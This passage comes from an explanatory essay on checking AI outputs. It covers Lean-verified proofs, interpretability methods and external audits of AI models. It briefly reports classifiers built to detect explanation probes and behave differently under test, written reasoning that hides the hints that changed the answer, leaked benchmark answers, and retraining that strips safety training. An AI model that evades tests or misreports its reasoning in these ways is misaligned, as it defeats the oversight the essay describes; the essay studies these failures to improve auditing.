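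Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the unchecked manuscripts, since they should be more suspicious of a persuasive proof if the model writes many wrong ones for each right one. The failures hardly matter for a result with a Lean proof, because a sound proof checker, unlike a test on sampled cases, rejects every wrong proof no matter how many the model tries.

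### Two proofs of one theorem

OpenAI's best-known result, from a month earlier, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found a proof that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Finding the proof took about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his work with Levent Alpöge, which the company denies. This dispute over credit does not affect the validity of the Lean check.

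A separate dispute concerns what the check covers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean code with OpenAI's written paper and found that they contain different arguments. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

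In their simplest example, they gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The code proved the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong. A model that has to keep revising its code until Lean accepts it tends to repair mistakes or replace arguments, and the procedure doesn't check that the proof still follows the original text.

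Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code supports the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. But a mathematician who uses the bound with m + 4 derivatives in her own work relies on a step that the Lean code doesn't establish.

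The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for solving the problem, said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. They had not yet released a numerical data file needed for one step, so outsiders could not fully check the claim.

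### Whether the statement is the right one

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, which may not be what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. Someone who carelessly used natural numbers could therefore write a valid proof that two different numbers can have a difference of zero, using 3 − 5 = 0 as the example.

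The same gap affects proofs about software. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is never out of order. In the engineers' terms, the program passes verification and fails validation. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

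The same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from the average. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had already carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

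People could find out what the proof proves without reading 17 million lines, because the statement and the definitions behind it are short enough to survey. Checking what a proof proves is harder when people agree less about how to state the problem. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. The physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

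### Whether the checker works

A bug in Lean's kernel could cause it to accept a false proof. To reduce this risk, people checked the Riemann proof with several programs written in different languages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one of them, nanoda, examined 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error. Rubinstein ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that had helped find the proof. Claude's involvement in the checks is not a concern because the checkers determined whether the proof passed, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the work.

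Repeating the check takes little time. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find the proof.

The checkers could still share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. But con-leche and one other checker come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some program had to check those proofs too. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so confidence in the basic rules has to come from elsewhere, mostly from mathematicians' understanding of them and from their long use without a contradiction.

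The American philosopher James Fetzer argued before Poss that no theoretical argument can fully establish what a physical machine will do. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he reasoned that a computer's behaviour is a question about causes, which only observation can answer. Several computer scientists attacked the article angrily, partly because they thought that people who verify programs already knew this and did not claim otherwise. Fetzer was right about the logic, but a proof can still remove most of the likely sources of error, because faulty programs are far more common than faulty chips.

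In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A proof that the software was correct would not have helped, but multiplying the processor's answer by 3,145,727 exposes the error, because the result is 256 too small. Checking an output avoids part of Fetzer's problem because it examines what the physical machine produced.

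The computer that does the checking is a physical machine too. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same file, so a chance fault in one machine does not plausibly explain the result. This is very strong empirical evidence of the kind Tymoczko described. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

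### Knowing that and understanding why

Hardwig thought that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For the Riemann hypothesis, the chain seems to end with people who have read the statement and run the checkers, since nobody has followed the whole proof. Alpöge admitted that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge, but wrote that having a proof is now clearly different from understanding it.

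The difference matters only for some purposes. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without knowing why the hypothesis holds. But almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians had mainly hoped that a proof would give them new ideas. To use an idea elsewhere, they have to know which parts of the argument are essential and what would happen if they changed an assumption. Rubinstein has begun a readable account with the help of several AI models, but his 265-page draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

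Mathematicians made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper "is not written for humans", although he thought serious rewriting could make it useful.

### Diagnoses and forecasts

The hospital has no such check for its X-ray program. Arithmetic can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051, but no calculation from the image and the score can settle whether a patient has pneumonia, because the image is only partial evidence about her lungs. Doctors can order a more detailed scan or wait to see how the illness develops, but both take time and can mislead. The vendor couldn't train the network to prove its diagnoses either. A proof would need a formal statement of exactly which images show pneumonia, and anyone who had that statement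 could probably write a program to apply it directly.

Forecasts can usually be checked only after people have acted on them, and sometimes not even then. If a program gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one shows that it was wrong. Comparing 100 such forecasts with the weather would test the program rather than check a single output. COMPAS scores are even harder to check. If a judge imprisons a defendant partly because of a high score, nobody will find out whether he would have offended if he had remained free.

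Other outputs are easy to check only when they report that something is present. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by reproducing it, but she has no comparably quick way to confirm a report that there are no bugs. If the X-ray program outlined a cloudy patch, the radiologist could judge the patch by looking at it. To check a report of healthy lungs, she would have to read the whole image, which is the work the hospital bought the program to reduce.

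## Explanations and interpretability as controls

A hospital that cannot check a diagnosis by calculation may still learn something from how the program reached it. For example, a network might recognise the portable X-ray machine instead of the disease. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network for chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable", which appeared on some images as a label for the equipment. Testing on more images from the same hospitals might not have revealed this, because patients who have portable X-rays tend to be sicker.

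Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postcode, don't need it. In their view, the need arises when people have not stated the whole problem formally. The hospital's problem was incompletely stated in this way, because nobody thought to specify that the program should ignore a word in the corner of the image.

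People can build a model simple enough to read, or they can take a finished black box and either explain its outputs or trace what happens inside it.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, one of the computer scientists who plotted COMPAS scores against age, thinks that courts and hospitals should use readable models wherever they can. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the whole of a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

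- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A person could have written these rules, but a program called CORELS found them by searching for the list with the lowest value of

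share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that misclassifies 34 per cent of cases has a total penalty of 0.37. Adding a fourth rule that reduces the errors to 33.5 per cent would raise the total to 0.375, so the program leaves it out. The search is hard because there are so many possible lists, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of them at once. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

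Another readable form is the points system, which doctors have long used. In one that Rudin reproduces, a prisoner gets a point for having two or more prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, but loses a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, has 2 points, which corresponds to a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest within three years. A 41-year-old with the same record has 0 points and a risk of 26.9 per cent. Either prisoner could check the sum and see exactly how much his age affected his score.

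A judge could also see what the model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A judge who doesn't know it cannot tell whether to adjust the score for an especially violent offence.

Rudin also estimates how often typing errors would affect a questionnaire as long as the one for COMPAS. If people mistype 1 per cent of answers, over half of questionnaires with more than 130 questions will contain an error. If only the 26 questions behind the subscales of the violence score matter, 23 per cent will contain a relevant error.

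Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model can be as accurate as a black box, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts such as age and prior arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent in performance on the same data. Being able to read the models helped much more, because the team could spot faults in the data, correct them and try again. She proposes banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well readable models perform.

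The proposal is persuasive for courts, but it is less clear what it would mean for the hospital, because an X-ray is an image, not a table of meaningful facts. Rudin concedes that deep learning has a large advantage with images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She suggests case-based models, which could justify a score with similar earlier images. A radiologist could compare the images but might still not know why the network rated them as similar.

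### One LIME explanation, step by step

If a model is too complicated to read, people can try to explain its outputs after the fact. A well-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring points.
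2. Make many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and run the black box on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Find the simple sum that best predicts the black box's scores from which patches are visible, counting errors on heavily weighted copies the most.

The method normally uses thousands of copies, but we can work through a case with two patches by hand. Suppose the X-ray program scores an image 0.92, and the two patches are a cloudy area in the lung and a corner with the word "portable". Each greyed patch halves a copy's weight.

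| Cloudy area | Corner label | Program's score | Weight | Score from the fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.92 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Visible | Grey | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Grey | Visible | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

LIME looks for three numbers a, b and c in

fitted score = a + b × (cloudy area visible) + c × (label visible)

where "visible" counts as 1 and "grey" as 0. It chooses the numbers that minimise the total of weight × (program's score − fitted score)² over the four rows. The answer is a = 0.14, b = 0.25 and c = 0.54. For this image, the label therefore contributes more than twice as much to the score as the cloudy area. A radiologist who learns this has good reason to distrust the 0.92, even if the patient turns out to have pneumonia.

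LIME does not use the network's weights. It runs a planned series of tests on altered images, so everything it produces belongs in what Ashby called the protocol. Its advantage over an ordinary test is that it can use inputs no patient will supply, such as the same X-ray with and without its label.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the test messages, at 88.6 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69 per cent. Anyone choosing between the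 two by accuracy on the test messages would have picked the wrong one. Most participants without training in machine learning picked the better one after seeing explanations of a few outputs.

Another experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. 27 graduate students saw ten of its classifications, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which patches of each photograph had influenced the classification, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had all studied machine learning, and snow is easy to recognise in a photograph, whereas radiologists might find it harder to interpret a highlighted patch of grey lung.

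The fitted sum can also be badly wrong. Suppose the program gives a score of 0.90 whenever the cloudy area or the label is visible, and 0.10 when both are hidden. With the same weights, LIME credits each of these patches with about 0.27, although hiding only one of them doesn't change the score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a sum may not describe such a model, and recommend measuring the fit. Here the fitted score misses the real one by up to 0.36, compared with 0.04 in the table, so a user who saw the error would be warned.

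*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that producing a LIME explanation introduces several uncertainties of its own. For instance, two runs on the same image will usually grey out different patches. The greyed images also look unlike anything a scanner produces, which a dishonest developer can exploit. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but detected the artificial ones LIME creates and did not discriminate on those, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test.

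### Whether an approximation can be good enough

Rudin objects more generally that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time misleads people the other 10 per cent, and they may not know when.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted its own formula to the scores. That formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this may be wrong, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that includes race can match the outputs of a model that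 uses only the other two. She suggests calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

She also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In one of her examples, the maps for labelling the same picture a Siberian husky and a flute look almost identical. Such a map shows which part of the image matters but not how the network uses it. If the hospital's program highlighted the lower left lung, the radiologist would not know whether it had responded to a cloudy area or to the edge of a rib.

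The case for explanations after the fact is mainly practical. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate a system's workings, but argues that they can still improve users' functional understanding of the system, raise the combined accuracy of doctors and systems, and help doctors justify their AI-assisted decisions. Functional understanding is roughly knowing what something does without knowing how it does it, as when a driver knows that her brakes work less well in the wet.

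Joshua Hatherley is less hopeful about explanations in *Data over dialogue* (2025). He says that they often need tailoring to a particular audience, and that some may influence users in ways that make a system less useful. He also complains that interest in explanation has led researchers to neglect justification. A radiologist can know which patches raised a score and still not know whether they are good evidence of pneumonia. The two positions are compatible, since the defence claims only that explanations are useful, not that they solve the problem of opacity.

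Rudin is right that an explanation cannot be perfect, but an imperfect one can still be useful. Doctors can rely on blood tests that are wrong more than one time in ten because someone has measured the tests' error rates. There is much less evidence of this kind for explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports proofs that some widely used methods of attributing a network's output to parts of its input can do no better than random guessing at how the network behaves. Oh adds that methods designed for a specific task can do much better. The hospital should therefore test an explanation method before relying on it, for example by adding the word "portable" to images and checking that the method detects any resulting change in the scores.

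### Features inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability looks at what goes on between the input and the output. Researchers try to identify what the activity inside a network represents, then change that activity to see whether the output changes as expected. A common procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activity of the units in one layer.
2. Train a second, simpler network to rewrite each record as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers call these patterns "features".
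3. Look at the inputs for which a feature is most active, and guess what it represents.
4. Strengthen or suppress the feature while the network runs, and compare the effect with the guess.

The second step is necessary because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In symbols, the procedure looks for

activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where each d is a feature, each a is its strength on this input, and nearly all the strengths are zero.

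In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied a method of this kind to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". They found features inside the model that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step towards its first answer. A model that had learned only a direct link between Dallas and Austin would have given the same first answer.

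The intervention is the most important step. Finding a feature that was active on all portable X-rays would show the hospital's vendor only that the network can detect the portable machine. If suppressing the feature lowered the scores for those images and left the others unchanged, that would be evidence that the network uses this information in its diagnoses. Hacking's biologists reasoned similarly when they injected cells under the microscope and watched what happened.

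This work covers only a small part of what large models do. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for short prompts, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and people needed a few hours to understand the result. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in the same month that features found in this way were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler technique, a small classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. These figures are from 2025 and do not measure how well people understand newer models. There are also theoretical obstacles. Oh cites a proof that finding a concise circuit, the set of connected parts that carries out a task, is typically NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network.

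A partial explanation can be enough to reject a system. If the vendor confirms that the X-ray network relies on the portable machine, the hospital can reject it without knowing what the rest of the network does. Finding nothing wrong is much weaker evidence when three-quarters of attempts at an explanation are unsatisfying.

### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is another output of the network and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints about the right answer to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that a model's written reasoning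 had become less reliable as evidence of what the model was doing.

Written reasoning can still expose a problem, as OpenAI's auditors found with GPT-5.2 and the leaked SWE-bench answers. Auditors should take such evidence seriously, but they should not be reassured when the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from medical AI ask more of it than they ask of the rest of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They were justified in using these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory implied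 that this would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

London concludes that regulators should limit each system to tasks on which its accuracy has been tested, and should not require explanations. If a hospital uses a less accurate program because it is easier to understand, some patients will go undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that doctors may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build one. Suppose a black box detects 95 in 100 pneumonias and doctors without it detect 85. If doctors consult it for only half their patients, they will detect 90 in 100 overall. An interpretable program that detects 92 would be better for patients if doctors used it every time.

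London's disagreement with Rudin is clearest in a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, which the two would probably interpret differently. A neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die more accurately than other models did, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. The researchers noticed the danger because a program had learned a readable set of rules from the same records, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk. They chose a simpler model that they could correct.

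London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, which was the question its data could answer. He thinks the mistake would have been to use it for a different question, and that people could avoid this by asking what the records covered. This is a fair point, but it relies on somebody thinking to ask. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed that asthmatic patients rarely died. People found the problem by reading the rules before any hospital acted on the predictions, whereas a test could have revealed it only after hospitals had changed how they treated asthmatic patients.

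The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that people need interpretability at all. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz 2022) reports her argument that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as justifying a model, dealing with discrimination, or combining a model's output with human judgement. She argues that they should pursue these goals directly, because each can be described without mentioning interpretability. For example, a hospital that fears its program misses pneumonia more often in women than in men can compare the program's error rates for the two groups without knowing anything about the network's features.

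Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan's conclusion is too quick. They suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself, and that it may also be a useful means to many ends, as money is. The comparison with money seems right for a control, because a hospital can compare error rates only for groups it has thought of. Nobody would have compared images with and without the word "portable" unless they suspected the label. Krishnan's advice works well for known dangers, but looking inside a model is most valuable for finding unknown ones. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similarly practical view, treating opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it could prevent people from ensuring that a model works for new patients or from making the best decisions with its help.

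### From the model to the disease

Scientists often want to use a model to learn about the world, not just about the model. Oh's main example is a study in which Lukas Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Doctors usually associate the disease with beta cells, which make insulin. But the explanations indicated that the best network relied more on other cells and on nerve tissue, and they also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that it was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and weight.

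Oh uses the diabetes study to defend explanations produced after the fact. Scientists often learn from simplified models, and he thinks they can also learn from a simplified account of a network if they know its limits and test the hypotheses they draw from it. He calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within acknowledged limits. In the study, the explanation supplied a hypothesis, and the tissue measurements were the evidence for it.

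*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) examines what the explanation contributes without such measurements. Oh and Jin call a model reliable if its outputs match what happens in the world, and an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the model. They argue that reliability and faithfulness together do not show that the model works as the phenomenon does, because neither involves a comparison with the causes of the disease. They support the argument with three cases.

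In a 2021 study, Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images set aside for testing, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which marked them differently. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were accurate, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as the cloudy areas in the lungs, so people needed some knowledge of X-rays to tell which was irrelevant.

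Next, Oh and Jin imagine a misleading feature that accompanies the disease in every population anyone can test. For example, staff might always position sick patients differently for the X-ray. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease would give the same outputs on every available image, so ordinary testing could not distinguish them. An image of a sick patient in a healthy person's position could, but by assumption no such image is available. Researchers would have to create one by editing an existing image, or find a ward that positions everyone in the same way. Either way, they would first have to suspect that position mattered.

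The last case is a model that is right about every possible input and relies on nothing irrelevant. It could still work differently from the thing it predicts, just as a counting circuit and a memory chip can light a lamp at the same switch settings. If a scientist has a faithful explanation of a model that happens to share the structure of the disease, her beliefs about the disease are true. But she would have had the same evidence if the model had worked in some other way, so Oh and Jin say that her beliefs are true by luck and are not knowledge.

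Oh and Jin consider the reply that scientists could build the right causal structure into the model. A faithful explanation would then describe the real structure, but only because the scientists had put it there. They conclude that an explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but that people need outside theory or experiments even to take the suggestion seriously. This applies to mechanistic interpretability too, because a more detailed account of a network still describes the network rather than the phenomenon it models.

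The argument is convincing about scientific discovery, but it is less of a problem for a hospital that only wants correct diagnoses. Oh and Jin agree with Durán that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions, so the hospital can ignore the last case. The case of the patients' positions still matters, because the program could start to fail as soon as staff adopted a new way of taking X-rays. A faithful explanation of the network's inner workings might reveal, as tests cannot, that it relied on position while its diagnoses were all still correct.

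Finding out whether the model relies on a patient's position would take the right kind of explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME cannot explain a model that labels brown-tinted photographs as "retro", because greying out patches doesn't remove the tint. Evidence of a patient's position is also spread over the whole image, so LIME would probably miss it. A feature inside the network might represent position more directly, but someone would have to find it, recognise it and suppress it. If the radiographers suspect that position matters, the hospital may do better to X-ray some patients in both positions, where this is safe, and compare the scores.

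## Audits and certification by third parties

Few hospitals could carry out all of these checks themselves, because they rarely employ anyone who can search a network for features, and a vendor may refuse to show them the weights. They usually rely on an audit, an examination by someone outside the company that built the program. Often they see only a certificate that states the result.

### From the developer's claim to the user

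A user who relies on a certificate also relies on everyone who contributed to it. The table lists what each contributor has to supply.

| Link | What it must supply | Example for the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | A statement precise enough to turn out false | "Version 3.1 misses fewer than 10 per cent of pneumonias in adults" |
| Evidence | Results that would probably have looked different if the claim were false | Scores and final diagnoses for patients whom the vendor did not choose |
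| Auditor | Skill, access to the evidence and no stake in the answer | A testing firm whose fee does not depend on the result |
| Certificate | What the auditor examined, when, and what she could not examine | "Tested in May on fixed scanners only" |
| User | A check that the certificate covers her own case | The radiologist confirms that the hospital runs version 3.1 on a fixed scanner |

Suppose a hospital manager thinks that each of the five is 95 per cent likely to have done its part, whatever the others did. She should be only about 77 per cent confident that all five did, since 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

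In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, recommends that evaluators build audits around a developer's stated safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This is a good way to avoid vague assurances. But a developer who chooses the claims can leave out a danger, so auditors should also be free to ask about anything the claims don't cover.

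A certificate can be accurate and still mislead people who don't know what it covers. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, but the certificate didn't mean that anyone had examined the silicone. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, while the company was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. French regulators discovered this in 2010, after about 300,000 women had received the company's implants. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the company's business records, although it had to act on signs of trouble.

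### What an auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish audits by what the developer lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do with the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | Run test images, with and without the word "portable" |
| Grey-box | Some internal information | Record the activity of a few units |
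| White-box | The weights, all internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Suppress a feature for the portable machine and see which scores change |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data or the developer's own test results | Find out that most of the portable images came from one intensive care unit |

An auditor can have access to either the documents or the weights without the other. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

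"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024) argues that querying a model is not enough to audit it. When the paper was published, outside audits of the leading models had mostly relied on queries, as far as was publicly known. Since nobody can try every input, an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and she will tend to miss failures that nobody has imagined.

The weights make this search much faster. Suppose an auditor is looking for a tiny change to an X-ray that would reverse the diagnosis. She wants to know how brightening each point in the image would affect the score. With the weights, she can use calculus to work this out for every point in one calculation, much as a training program works out how each weight affects the error. Without them, the simplest method is to brighten one point at a time, which takes a million queries for an image of 1,000 by 1,000 points.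 (There are quicker methods, but they give only estimates.)

Access to the weights is less of an advantage in attacking language models, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as the brightness of a pixel can. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive with those that use the weights. However, they point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, were first developed on a model with public weights.

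Queries also test the whole product, not the model alone. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that screens its answers. The difference matters if a thief could steal the model without the filter. An auditor who can retrain the model can look for abilities that it does not normally display. Researchers have undone nearly all of a model's safety training by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples.

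Casper and colleagues think that internal access can also provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect cases in which it treats conservatives and liberals alike. With internal access, she can also train a classifier to detect a user's politics from the activity inside the model. If no classifier can do so, the model probably lacks the information it would need to treat the two groups differently. This is stronger evidence than a list of even-handed answers, but one failed attempt may only mean that the classifier was too weak.

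Documents about an AI system help an auditor decide what to examine. If she knows who labelled the training data, she can test for the biases those people are likely to have. If she has the developer's test results, she can spend her time on what the developer did not test. Access to the training data also lets her check whether it contains the answers to a public test.

The article's title is too strong for some of the claims an auditor might check. To estimate how often the X-ray program errs on a hospital's current patients, an auditor needs a random sample, the final diagnoses and the ability to run the program. She needs more than this to check a vendor's claim that no small change to an image will reverse a diagnosis, or that the program will work equally well in hospitals it has never seen. Three of the article's many contributors worked at Apollo Research, which needs access for its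 own work, but this does not affect whether the arguments are sound.

Developers object that wider access could lead to leaks of trade secrets or model weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors write tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to be run on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors who examine nuclear facilities on site. Whatever the arrangement, Casper and colleagues want auditors to publish what access they had, because a weak audit can give people false confidence.

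### Proof without disclosure

For some questions, cryptography lets a developer prove a claim without showing an auditor anything secret. The simplest tool is a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The vendor combines the file of weights with a random number r and puts both through a public function H that produces a short code:

c = H(weights, r)

The vendor publishes c, a code computed from the model's weights and a value r. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from c, and the vendor cannot feasibly find different weights that produce the same c. If the vendor publishes c before the hospital chooses its test images, it can't later substitute a version adjusted to those images. An auditor who receives the weights and r can recompute c and confirm that she has the right version.

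A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Suppose a host has seated her guests at three tables and wants to convince a sceptic that no enemies sit together, but does not want to reveal the seating plan. They could proceed as follows:

1. The host renumbers the tables at random and puts each guest's table number in a sealed envelope.
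2. The sceptic names one pair of enemies.
3. The host opens those two envelopes. If the numbers are the same, her claim is false.
4. They repeat this with new table numbers and new envelopes.

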